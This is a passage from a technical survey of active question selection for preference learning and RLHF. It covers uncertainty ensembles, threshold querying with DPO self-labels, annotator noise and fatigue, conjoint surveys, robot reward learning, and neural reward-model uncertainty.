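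The 100 members of the ensemble share one large model, because 100 full language models would require far too much computation. Each member adds two small networks on top. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the answers. On responses like those the annotator has already judged, the learning network can compensate for the random one, so the members come to agree. Elsewhere, the random networks still make them disagree. This helps preserve uncertainty early in training, when the members of an ordinary ensemble may agree too soon. The added networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

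As the policy changes, it produces new responses, so the rule keeps getting new pairs to choose from. Because these pairs come from the current policy, the rule avoids the problem that Hu and colleagues found with old clips. Asghari and colleagues did not choose the prompts this way, but they suggest it as a next step.

They also tried updating the policy directly from the answers, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than the offline method but much worse than their online method, so a developer who uses DPO can't assume the same gain.

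#### The projected 1,000-fold gain

The tenfold gain at 20,000 answers was measured, although with a simulated annotator. The 1,000-fold gain at a million answers is extrapolated from the fitted win-rate curves. For curves of this form, the gain can grow 100-fold while the number of answers grows 50-fold only if the exponent for information-directed exploration is about 2.2 times the exponent for the offline method. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230-fold at a million answers, and 2.6 would give about 5,200-fold.

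The projection also extends far beyond the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts and asked one question per prompt, so it could collect at most 200,000 answers. The projection is for a million answers, five times that limit, and the offline method would need a billion, or 5,000 times the limit, to match the projected result.

Both fitted curves approach a win rate of 100%, but the real limit may be lower. Some prompts have only one sensible short answer, so the trained model and the reference model may both give it. Each response then has about a 50% chance of being preferred, however much the model is trained. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the win rate could not exceed 95%. The actual win rates would flatten near this limit, and the fitted formula would no longer predict the gain.

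The offline curve might also flatten earlier, because all its answers are about responses from the starting model. No number of offline answers would then match the online method's performance, and the efficiency gain at that level would be infinite. A very large gain can therefore mean that the baseline has stopped improving, even if the tested method is improving only slowly.

### Choosing what to compare the current policy with

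Asking about the current policy's responses doesn't guarantee a useful question. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse methods that favour responses with uncertain but possibly high rewards. They show that some of these methods can keep asking for the wrong comparison for a very long time.

In a simple version of their example, response A has a reward of 1, and the only other responses, B and C, have a reward of 0. The method measures its uncertainty about B and C relative to A. It starts by drawing two responses at random, and with probability 4/9 neither is A. In that case, the person's answer gives no information about how B or C compares with A, so either might still be much better than A. The policy therefore produces B and C almost every time, and the system keeps asking the person to compare them.

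How long this lasts depends on the ratio of the largest possible reward to the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model. If that ratio is 10, Li and Yan's result implies at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far from the best one for about 11,000 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues' selection rule has a similar limitation because it can't select a response that the policy never generates.

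A possible solution is to compare each new response with one from the original model. But if the original model is bad, the new response wins almost every time, so the answer provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The responses used for comparison then improve during training, and each comparison addresses the uncertainty that led the system to change its policy. They prove that this method avoids the extremely long delays, but only for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses.

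Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, use the same pairing for a different reason. As a policy settles, two samples of its behaviour become more alike, until comparing them is almost useless. Drawing one sample from an older policy keeps the two different.

### Asking only when the system is unsure

The methods so far ask a set number of questions at each stage. With a threshold rule, the number can vary. The system checks each pair as it arrives and asks a person only if its uncertainty about that pair exceeds a certain level. It asks often early in training and less as it learns, so the developer doesn't have to plan a schedule.

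Wu and Sun's version draws two reward models at random from the system's current beliefs. If their estimates of the reward difference between the options are, on average, further apart than the threshold, it asks. A higher threshold saves questions but increases the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy. Over T rounds, and ignoring constants and other factors, their algorithm has

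regret of about T^(1−c) and about T^(2c) questions,

where the developer picks c between 0 and 1/2 by setting the threshold. Over a million rounds, c = 1/4 gives about 1,000 questions and a regret of about 32,000. At c = 1/2, the system may ask in every round, and the regret falls to about 1,000. Halving the regret always takes about four times as many questions. Wu and Sun cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off for every problem, as far as the dependence on T is concerned.

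The trade-off is less severe if the best response is always clearly better than the others. Ji, He and Gu assume in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) that the best response's reward exceeds that of any worse response by at least Δ. The number of questions is then at most on the order of d²/Δ², where d is the number of features, however long training continues. Halving Δ quadruples this limit. The developer needs to know Δ to set the threshold, and trying several values to find it could use up some of the answers the method is meant to save.

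#### Using the model's own labels

Ji and colleagues also developed a practical version for DPO, in which the policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response. If the two implied rewards are close, the system asks a person. If they are far apart, it takes the response with the higher reward as the winner and trains on that label as though a person had chosen it. (The inequality in their printed formula points the other way, but their explanation and query counts fit this description.)

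DPO has an advantage at the start of training. The policy is identical to the reference model, so every implied reward difference is zero and the system requests a human label for every pair. It starts using its own labels only after human answers have changed the policy.

At the main threshold of 1.5, the system labels a pair itself instead of asking a person when the Bradley–Terry model gives one response at least an 82% chance of winning. If the model has estimated the reward difference correctly, its label is less noisy than a person's, because a person would pick the worse response up to 18% of the time. If the model has the order wrong, training on that label makes it more confident in the mistake. The system then becomes less likely to ask about similar pairs, where a person's answer could have corrected it.

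The researchers tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter language model. They used a public dataset of about 62,000 prompts, each with two responses and a recorded preference, and revealed a preference only when the system requested it. They measured accuracy on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

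| Training | Queries | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| Threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| Threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 | 47.56 | 24.41 |
| Threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| Threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 | 43.20 | 29.26 |
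| Threshold 0.8, without the model's own labels | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 29.26 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the method used about half as many queries as full DPO and had a slightly higher average. Ji and colleagues say in the 2024 version of the paper that it outperforms DPO, but in the abstract of the journal version, Ji, He and Gu (2025) say only that it matches DPO. The more modest claim fits the table better, because the higher average comes entirely from TruthfulQA, and full DPO is ahead by an average of 0.3 points on the other five benchmarks.

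The saving also looks smaller when compared with DPO partway through training. After 35,700 queries, ordinary DPO had made 96% of its eventual improvement in the average score. By this measure, much of the second half of the dataset was unnecessary even without a rule for choosing questions.

In the last row, the system skips the confident pairs instead of labelling them itself. It did slightly worse with 38,000 queries than ordinary DPO did with 35,700. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that the threshold selected more informative questions. The benefit seems to come from training on the model's own labels, a form of semi-supervised learning.

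Those labels can also make the model worse. With a threshold of 1.0, the system asked only 16,000 questions and labelled the rest of the pairs itself. The model's GSM8K score was 20.39, down from 27.90 before any preference training, though its TruthfulQA score was the highest in the table. Ji and colleagues suggest that overfitting or unstable training may explain the weaker results on some benchmarks. Confident errors in the model's own labels could also contribute, but this can't be confirmed from the benchmark scores. A developer could check by asking people about a random sample of the pairs the model labelled. With a threshold of 1.5, checking 500 pairs this way would add less than 2% to the number of queries.

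## The person who answers

A selection rule may give a high score to a question that nobody can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move when it picks up plates. The person's ideal speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, so a rule designed to halve the range selects a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would provide one bit of information, but the two movements look the same and the person has to guess.

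Suppose reward falls by one unit for each metre per second away from the ideal, and the person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. They would pick the better of the two speeds at most 55% of the time, and the expected information gain is only 0.007 bits. Comparing 2.5 with 7.5 metres per second also divides the range at 5, but the difference is easy to see, and the expected information gain is 0.74 bits, about 100 times as much.

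### Pairs that look identical

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, met this problem when they moved from simulated annotators to people. They wanted to train robots with no more than about a hundred answers. For robot-arm tasks, they first trained a reward model on simulated answers about ten other tasks, then adapted it to the new one. In simulation, this method generally matched PEBBLE's performance while using a twentieth as many queries.

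The selection rule picked the pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. In simulation, this helped on some tasks and made no difference on others. When people had to answer, the chosen pairs often looked identical, since two clips might differ only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints.

Hejna and Sadigh responded by letting people skip a pair. They also asked more random queries, which made up the first half of the budget on the two robot-arm tasks, and trained the policy for longer between sessions. They introduced these changes together, so the results don't show how much each one helped. In the main experiments, one expert user answered the queries, with two runs per method.

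Skipping prevents some wrong answers, but it still takes the person's time, and Hejna and Sadigh counted skipped pairs towards the budget. *DAPPER* (2025) measured how often people can't choose between two robot behaviours when the correct answer is the one closer to a set target. Participants judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, and always right once the behaviours were different enough.

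At 80% accuracy, an answer provides 0.28 bits about which option is better. If people answer only 40% of such queries, and the system learns nothing from the rest, each query provides 0.11 bits on average. A calculation based on perfect answers could give the same query a full bit.

The robot's behaviour also affects how easy the questions are to answer. On the robot-arm tasks, the user skipped fewer pairs and answered more accurately with the pretrained reward model than with PEBBLE. The pretrained model had already led the robot to interact with objects. Near the end of training on a window-closing task, the user could compare a closed window with an open one, while PEBBLE's question showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

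*CLARIFY* (2025) changes the selection rule to favour pairs that people can tell apart. In a small test on a simulated walking robot, with three runs of 100 human answers each, people found its pairs clearer than those of an earlier method and labelled them more accurately.

### Including the person's uncertainty in the score

Bıyık and colleagues traced the problem to a selection rule called volume removal, which was popular in robotics at the time. For two options, its score is 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the person will choose the first. The score is highest at p = 0.5, whatever the reason for the uncertainty, so the rule has the same weakness as entropy sampling. They proved that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score. They argue that the rule worked in practice only because the search for the best pair usually stopped at a different pair that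 merely scored higher than similar pairs.

Expected information gain avoids this because of its second term, the average entropy of the answer under each hypothesis, which Bıyık and colleagues interpret as the person's uncertainty about what to answer. Volume removal gives its top score both to a pair of flats that are tied under every hypothesis and to a pair for which the hypotheses predict opposite answers with high confidence. Information gain scores the second pair higher, and the person would find that pair easy whichever hypothesis is true, so no separate measure of difficulty is needed.

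This works only if the answer model is realistic. In a model where people never make mistakes, the second term is zero and comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second again scores one bit.

Whether people can answer the questions also depends on the reward model. Bıyık and colleagues used a weighted sum of a few features, so two nearly identical movements must have nearly equal rewards. A neural network can assign very different rewards to clips that people can't tell apart. If one member of an ensemble scores the first clip much higher and another scores the second much higher, information gain will also rank the pair highly. This may partly explain why Hejna and Sadigh got unanswerable questions, even though they measured disagreement about the person's choice rather than about the size of the reward.

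#### Letting people say "about equal"

Bıyık and colleagues also gave simulated users a third answer, "About Equal". Their formula includes a number δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. The chance of choosing A becomes

1 / (1 + e^(δ − (r_A − r_B))),

and the chance of choosing B follows by swapping the two rewards. The remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With δ = 1 and equal rewards, the person gives that answer 46% of the time and chooses each option 27% of the time. If A's reward is 2.2 higher, they choose A 77% of the time, B 4% and "About Equal" 19%.

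The system can infer from an "About Equal" answer that the two rewards are probably close, whereas it learns nothing from a skip it discards. In simulation, using these answers instead of discarding them sped up learning on three of four tasks and had very little effect on the fourth.

#### The user study

Fifteen people answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm reaching for an object. Each person answered 30 questions per task without the "About Equal" option. Half of the questions came from volume removal and half from information gain, in random order.

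After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it had been to choose. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks, and reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs on the two simulated tasks. At the end of the simulated tasks, participants saw the best behaviour according to each learned reward, and significantly preferred the one based on the reward learned with information gain.

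The study is good evidence that information gain works better with people than volume removal. It didn't include random questions, so it can't show that information gain works better than random selection. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection, and the two options in a random pair usually differ enough to make the choice easy.

### When very different options are hard to compare

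Under the Bradley–Terry model, people may confuse similar options but answer reliably when the reward difference is large. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people also struggle when two items have too little in common to compare. Its method, Info-Synth, therefore uses a different answer model.

Like Jamieson and Nowak, they assume that the person prefers items closer to an ideal point. Write d_A and d_B for the squared distances of A and B from that point. The chance of preferring A is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

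z = (d_B − d_A) / (σ√(d_A² + d_B²)),

where σ sets the amount of noise. The denominator grows with distance because the model assumes that people judge an item less precisely the further it is from their ideal.

Suppose someone's ideal room temperature is 21°C and σ is 0.3. The table gives their chance of choosing the better of two temperatures. For the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is minus the squared distance from 21°C.

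| Temperatures compared | Bradley–Terry | Info-Synth's model |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9°C and 20.1°C | 60% | 71% |
| 19°C and 21°C | 98% | 97% |
| 10°C and 30°C | over 99.9% | 71% |

The models' predictions differ most for the last pair. At 10°C and 30°C, both rooms are uncomfortable, and in Info-Synth's model a person may be unsure which is worse. Comparisons of very different items can still be reliable, though. The result depends only on the ratio of d_A to d_B, so a room at 21°C beats one at 30°C 97% of the time. For the same reason, no answer can be more than 97% reliable at this noise level. This is more realistic than the Bradley–Terry model, in which mistakes almost disappear.

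Because the model uses only the ratio, it is unrealistic for small differences. It predicts that someone whose ideal is 20.1°C would choose 20.1°C over 20.0°C 97% of the time, although few people could feel the difference. The model has no equivalent of δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive.

Info-Synth asks about two options on opposite sides of its current estimate of the ideal point, along the direction where it is most uncertain. As a first approximation, the distance from the estimate to each option is the square root of the total variance. If the estimate is 20°C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, it asks about 18°C and 22°C. Once the standard deviation has fallen to half a degree, it asks about 19.5°C and 20.5°C. If this continues, the options eventually become too similar to tell apart.

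Nadagouda and colleagues collected no new answers from people. They used simulated answers in some tests and existing human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts in others. In a test on tuning a simulated robot's controls, Info-Synth did better than both random questions and a search through a pool of candidates. But the simulated annotator almost always chose the better option when it was much better, as Bradley–Terry assumes. So the result supports creating questions freely instead of picking them from a pool, but not the claim that people find very different options hard to compare. In *DAPPER*, people's answers became more accurate as the behaviours grew further apart, at least over the range tested.

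### Telling people what to look at

Researchers can help people answer as the answer model assumes, instead of making the model fit people better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests this idea with short segments of a simulated delivery task. Someone comparing two segments might judge the reward collected during each one, or how promising the situation is at the end. A system that assumes people judge only the collected reward will misread answers based on how promising the final situation is.

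In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) explain to people which part of a comparison matters. A person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee across a table. The person may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from someone sitting nearby. The robot then holds a misleading belief about that distance, and ordinary active selection has to use its first questions to correct it.

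An existing method uses variation in the demonstrations to identify features that the person conveyed poorly, and a language model to filter out irrelevant ones. Merker and colleagues use the results to build a new prior:

- For features that the person conveyed well, the prior keeps what the demonstrations taught.
- For poorly conveyed features, it discards the learned weights and treats all values as equally plausible.
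- For irrelevant features, it keeps the weights close to zero.

Most of the uncertainty now concerns the poorly conveyed features, so the usual information-gain rule picks pairs that differ in them. The robot also explains each question by naming the features it is uncertain about and asking the person to focus on them. When it interprets the answer, it assumes that the person ignored all other features.

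#### The gain in simulation

Merker and colleagues tested the prior on two simulated tasks with one or two poorly conveyed features, 20 combinations in all. They used each learned reward to pick the best 20 movements from a test set, then measured their average true reward relative to the range of true rewards in the set. The new prior outperformed standard active selection by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. These figures compare performance after the same number of questions, so they don't measure how many questions the prior saves.

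The method depends on correctly identifying which features the person conveyed poorly. If the robot wrongly includes a feature, it discards good information and performs worse until the person's answers replace it.

Explanations helped early on, but performance later declined when only one feature was poorly conveyed. If the person looks only at the mug's distance from someone, their answers can show that more distance is better, but not how much closer to the laptop the mug may go to achieve it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the first feature becomes clear, but have not yet tested this.

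#### The user study

Twelve people each tried all four combinations of the standard or new prior, with or without explanations. In each combination, they answered ten questions about a task where the laptop was the poorly conveyed feature and ten about a task where the nearby person was, so each person answered 80 questions.

After ten questions, both the new prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced participants' reported workload. The prior alone had no effect on workload. Participants who ranked the four versions showed no significant preference for the explanations. Some liked knowing where to look, but one was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others.

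The researchers told participants what the robot should value, so that they could measure how well it learned. They also gave the robot the correct list of poorly conveyed features. The study therefore tests how well people can communicate a known goal when that list is correct. Being told what to look at might influence someone who is still working out their own preferences.

### Choosing whom to ask

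People differ in how accurately they answer. Hejna and Sadigh had four users train a simulated arm to reach a hidden target, with 48 queries per policy. The results with their method held up well until a user's accuracy fell below about 75%.

Suppose two responses are equally likely to be better, and a system can ask either an expert who is right 90% of the time or a less experienced annotator who is right 75% of the time. The expert's answer provides 0.53 bits of information and the other annotator's provides 0.19. It takes four independent answers from less experienced annotators to match one from the expert, so the expert is worth almost four times the pay per answer. If the less experienced annotators all make the same mistake, such as preferring the longer response, more answers from them won't correct it.

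The expert's advantage also depends on the question. These accuracies match the earlier example, with reliabilities of 1 and 0.5 and a reward difference of 2.2. When the rewards differ by only 0.5, the expert's answer provides almost four times as much information as the other annotator's. When they differ by 6, it provides only about a third more. A developer with a mixed group could therefore send the close comparisons to experts and the clear ones to everyone else.

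This assumes that all annotators share the same preferences and differ only in how accurately they express them. An oncologist may be the right person to judge whether a treatment summary is correct, but a patient can better judge whether it is reassuring. If the system treats the patient's disagreement as a mistake, it will learn the oncologist's preferences instead.

### Time and fatigue

One of Hejna and Sadigh's users trained four policies at once on a door-closing task and got through up to 400 queries in about an hour. That is roughly nine seconds per query, including skips and any waiting. Harder questions usually take longer.

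Suppose a system needs 20 bits of information and no answer repeats information from another. An easy question provides 0.25 bits and takes one minute, while a hard one provides 0.5 bits and takes three minutes.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Information per question | 0.25 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Queries needed | 80 | 40 |
| Time per question | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Total time | 80 minutes | 120 minutes |

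Asking the hard questions halves the number of queries but takes 40 minutes longer. If the developer pays a fixed amount per answer, the annotators earn half as much for working longer.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract such costs from the expected information gain, so the designer has to decide how many bits a minute is worth. At 0.1 bits per minute, the easy question has a net value of 0.15 bits and the hard one 0.2, so the rule picks the hard one even though it provides less information per minute. At 0.15 bits per minute, the values are 0.1 and 0.05, and the rule picks the easy one. Dividing by the cost, as *QUIVER* does, avoids this problem when the person's time is the limit.

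Fatigue reduces the value of later answers. If someone's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% during a session, each answer provides about a third as much information as before. Active selection could make this worse, because the pairs still undecided late in a session are often the closest ones. The system may also give later answers too much weight if it assumes constant accuracy. Bıyık and colleagues' rule can penalize a question based on how many similar ones the person has already seen, which would discourage repetition.

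Subtracting the cost also gives a rule for when to stop, which is when every remaining question costs more than its information is worth. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for their measure, because earlier answers cannot, on average, increase how much a later question adds. If no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions is either. The proof doesn't apply when the aim is to improve a decision, because two questions can then be worth asking together even if neither is worth asking alone, as in the earlier choice between flats C and D.

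## Results in surveys, robotics and simulated control

People will answer only so many questions, so it matters how much has to be learned from their answers. A market researcher may want only a few numbers from each customer, such as how much more they would pay for a larger screen. A robot's reward model can have thousands of weights, and a wearable robot may also have to learn how each person's body responds to it. Researchers have tested deliberately chosen questions at both extremes, with mixed results.

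### A few weights

Conjoint analysis is a survey method for measuring how much people value each feature of a product. Respondents compare products that differ in several features, and the researcher estimates a weight for each feature from their choices. In a conventional survey, everyone answers the same questions. Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003), in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, proposed and tested a way to adapt the questions to each respondent.

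Suppose a survey estimates two weights, the extra monthly rent someone would pay for a shorter commute and the extra they would pay for a garden, and each is between $0 and $400. The possible pairs of values fill a square. Asking whether the person would pay $200 for the shorter commute cuts the square down the middle. Asking them to choose between a flat with the shorter commute and a flat with a garden, at the same rent, cuts it along the diagonal. After a few answers, the pairs that fit all of them form a polygon, or a polyhedron if there are more features. A good next question cuts through the centre of this region.

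A cut through the centre of mass always removes at least 37% of such a region, however many features there are. Suppose the survey has to shrink the region's volume by a factor of ten for each weight. This takes 3.3 questions per weight if each answer removes half of what remains, and about five if each removes only 37%. For eight weights, that is between 27 and 40 questions.

In this survey, random questioning takes about five times as many questions as careful choice, regardless of the number of features. If each random question tests one weight at a price drawn from its whole range, narrowing that range to a tenth of its width takes about 18 questions per weight, or 144 for eight weights. The ratio stays the same because the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of weights under both methods.

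The calculation assumes that people never make mistakes, that a weighted sum describes their preferences, and that the survey can include any question. As with simple halving, a single wrong answer would rule out the person's true weights. The survey therefore needs methods for choosing questions and for estimating weights from inconsistent answers, and Toubia and colleagues developed algorithms for both.

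### Teaching a simulated car to drive

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied a similar idea to robots. In their main test, a simulated car learned how a person wanted it to drive by having them compare two possible drives at a time. The software constructed each pair instead of choosing from a collection of recordings. It ensured that the car's movements were physically possible, and the scene could include other moving vehicles or people.

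Their selection rule is volume removal, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues later criticised for choosing questions that people couldn't answer. It reduces the plausibility of each hypothesis instead of ruling any out completely. In the form that Bıyık and colleagues analysed, each hypothesis keeps a share of its plausibility equal to the probability it gave to the person's answer. If the average predicted chance of choosing the first drive is p, that choice leaves a total of p and removes 1 − p. The other choice removes p. The expected removal is therefore

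p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

Suppose a person cares mostly about either speed or distance from other cars, and both hypotheses are equally plausible. Shown a particular pair of drives, the person would have a 90% chance of choosing the first under the speed hypothesis and a 10% chance under the distance hypothesis. If the person chooses the first drive, the weights of the two hypotheses fall from 0.5 each to 0.45 for speed and 0.05 for distance. The answer has removed half of the total weight and made the speed hypothesis nine times as plausible as the distance hypothesis.

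If the two drives are identical, each hypothesis keeps 0.25 of the original total, so the answer again removes half even though the system has learned nothing. The flaw that Bıyık and colleagues found arises because the rule measures how much plausibility an answer removes but not how the rest is distributed.

In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues' method reached the desired reward faster than both a method that didn't choose its questions actively and one that didn't construct its own questions. The second comparison matters because a system that can create new drives isn't limited to those in an existing pool. They also proved a bound on the number of queries their method needs to converge, and they tried it with real people.

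### Learning how the person responds

A car's software can calculate the features of a drive before anyone watches it. This is harder for a device that someone wears, such as a motorised leg brace, because the same setting may save energy for one person and tire another. The designer finds out only by having the person try it. Before a system can present a particular pair of outcomes for comparison, it has to work out which settings would produce them.

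*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* addresses this problem by training two models at the same time. One predicts the physical outcomes of each setting, and the other predicts how much the person values those outcomes. In each query, the person tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one. The researchers assume that each trial takes two minutes.

The method was tested on 30 simulated users, with eight adjustable settings and eight measured outcomes. Each user had a different reward function, which was a smooth curve rather than a weighted sum. The simulation added small errors to the settings, larger errors to the measurements, and noise to the user's judgement. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, users chose the worse of two outcomes 24% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.02, 8% at 0.04, and almost never at 0.08.

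The researchers compared random settings with two active rules, mutual information (another name for expected information gain) and their own rule, boundary lookahead. They counted how many queries each rule needed before the system predicted 90% of test comparisons correctly.

| Selection rule | Queries needed | Efficiency gain | Time with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 1 | 32 hours |
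| Mutual information | 563 | 1.7 | 19 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 2.3 | 14 hours |

These counts come from the average learning curves. For some individual users, the error was still above 10% when the experiment ended at 1,000 queries, so the researchers extrapolated from a fitted curve. This probably happened most often with random selection, whose average error fell below 10% only shortly before the experiment ended, so its figures for individual users are the least certain.

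The number of queries needed depended more on the choice of test comparisons than on the choice of rule. The researchers drew equal numbers of pairs from four ranges of reward difference, starting at 0.02, so near-ties made up a large part of the test. On pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, boundary lookahead needed about 50 queries. Someone choosing a comfortable setting may not care about smaller differences, and could then finish in under two hours instead of 14.

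#### How boundary lookahead works

Mutual information scores a question by how much its answer would reveal, and boundary lookahead by how much that answer would help with other comparisons.

The software starts with several thousand possible settings and picks 32 whose comparison with the current setting is still in doubt and whose physical outcome is partly unknown. For each candidate query, it estimates how both models would change after either answer and how much doubt about the 32 comparisons would remain on average. The next trial uses the candidate expected to reduce this doubt most.

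The extra calculation takes little time compared with the two-minute trials. Choosing a query took 1.15 seconds with boundary lookahead and 0.78 seconds with mutual information, and the software can do this between trials.

#### Why information gain fell behind random selection

The researchers also varied the number of settings and outcomes. Mutual information needed fewer queries than random selection when the number was low, but its advantage shrank as the number grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage throughout.

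The researchers think that mutual information favored questions about parts of the outcome space where the system had little data. There, reward functions that fit all the answers so far can still make opposite predictions. Such places become much more common as dimensions are added. Near the limits of an outcome's range, for example, the model has data on only one side and has to extrapolate. If every outcome is on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of possible combinations with at least one value within 0.1 of a limit rises from 36% with two outcomes to 83% with eight.

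A question about one of these remote combinations can have a high expected information gain because the reward functions disagree about it. The answer settles that disagreement but may reveal little about the rest of the space, and many other remote combinations remain to ask about. Random selection spreads its questions more evenly. Boundary lookahead gives a low score to a question whose answer would affect few other comparisons.

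This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers increased the numbers of settings and outcomes together, so the system had to learn larger models of both the body and the person's preferences. Mutual information also treated each predicted outcome as certain. If the prediction was wrong, the person compared a different pair of outcomes from the one the rule had selected. In the tests with eight outcomes, the model of the body was less accurate under mutual information than under the other two rules. Part of the failure may therefore come from poor outcome predictions. These wouldn't affect a system that can calculate its features in advance.

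In the eight-outcome experiment, mutual information also did worse than random selection on the easiest test pairs, those with the largest reward differences. A rule that concentrates on uncertain cases can do poorly on others, and a test consisting of near-ties would not reveal this.

#### The effect of noise

As described earlier, noise increased the relative advantage of the active rules, although all three rules needed more queries. In the search for a rent threshold, by contrast, mistakes made halving much less effective. The results differ because halving is close to perfect when nobody makes mistakes, so noise can only reduce its advantage. Neither active rule came near that standard here, even without noise, so they had a smaller advantage to lose.

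The active rules also had an advantage because their formulas used the true amount of noise in the simulated judgements. A system working with real people would have to estimate the noise from their answers. If its estimate was too low, it would overvalue near-ties and might waste questions on them.

#### What the reward model leaves out

A linear reward model never reached the 90% target. Leaving outcomes that the user cared about off the model's list raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant ones raised it only a little.

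If someone cares about pressure on the knee but the device measures only speed and energy use, two settings with the same speed and energy use look identical to the reward model, even if one of them hurts. The person's choice between them is informative, but the model cannot represent that information. The researchers recommend keeping any outcome that might reasonably matter and leaving out measurements that there is little reason to include. Leaving those out matters more for a system that uses mutual information, because every added outcome enlarges the space.

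The exact shape of the users' preferences mattered less. The reward model assumed a particular kind of smooth function, and the researchers had used the same kind to create the simulated users. When they created users with three other kinds of function, the error after 1,000 queries was between 6.4% and 7.7%, compared with 6.9% for the matching kind. This makes it less likely that the main result depended on that match, although all four kinds of user were fairly simple.

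#### From predictions to settings

Once the questions are over, the system has to recommend a setting. When it could use any setting, mutual information and boundary lookahead led to recommendations of about the same quality after 1,000 queries, even though boundary lookahead gave better predictions.

They did help when the researchers restricted the settings, as a new device or a safety rule might. The researchers created 210 sets of restrictions, each limiting four of the eight settings to part of their range, and reused the trained models without asking more questions. On average, boundary lookahead gave the best recommendations. Similarly, in the earlier example of the ten flats, predicting how someone would rank all ten is useful if the best one may no longer be available tomorrow.

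Nobody has yet tried the method on people. Even with the best rule, each user would have to wear the device for about 14 hours to meet the simulation's strict standard, and real users may tire or change their preferences in that time.

### Neural network reward models

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues did not show why choosing questions by disagreement did worse than random selection on some tasks. The rule might have been poor, or three networks might have been too few to give a useful estimate of uncertainty.

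*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* helps separate these explanations. It tests three selection rules and five ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, and compares each with random selection using the same training method.

The experiments used 12 sets of recordings from D4RL, a public collection of simulated control tasks. Some show robots running, hopping or walking, some show a robot hand twirling a pen, and the rest come from mazes. Each task had a pool of 150,000 pairs of short clips. The reward model first learned from eight answers and then from answers to 60 more questions, chosen either actively or at random. A simulated annotator answered according to the Bradley–Terry model and preferred the worse clip in roughly 5% to 15% of pairs.

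Two of the five methods are dropout and an ensemble of five networks. The other three work as follows:

- The Laplace approximation trains one network and fits a bell-shaped distribution around its weights.
- Last-layer sampling trains the whole network but draws many possible versions of its final layer only.
- The subspace method, which the researchers developed, allows the weights to vary only along 200 directions and keeps a bell-shaped distribution over positions along them. It updates this distribution after each answer without retraining on the earlier ones.

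#### Better questions or better training

The researchers measured the log probability that each model assigned to the annotator's answers on 3,000 test pairs. They summarised the whole learning curve by the area under it, adjusted for the length of the experiment. The next table shows the results when they chose questions by expected information gain.

| Method | Active selection minus random selection | Lead of the active subspace method over this method's active version |
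|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Subspace method | 0.01 | – |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.25 |

Active selection produced a statistically significant gain for the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling, but not for the subspace method or dropout. The method with the best overall results was one of the two without a significant gain.

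Comparing the two columns shows how much the results depended on the training method. With random questions, the subspace method was about 0.16 ahead of the ensemble. It also did slightly better than the ensemble did with actively chosen questions. A developer who compared only the subspace method with chosen questions and the ensemble with random ones would find a gain of about 0.17 and might credit it to better questions, though nearly all of it came from better training.

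Some of this lead existed before any of the 60 queries, since the subspace method often started well ahead of the others. The researchers suggest that it had overfitted less to the first eight answers. It also did best in another test where they gave it only five sampled networks, the same number as the ensemble, instead of the 100 in the main test, so its lead didn't come from drawing more samples.

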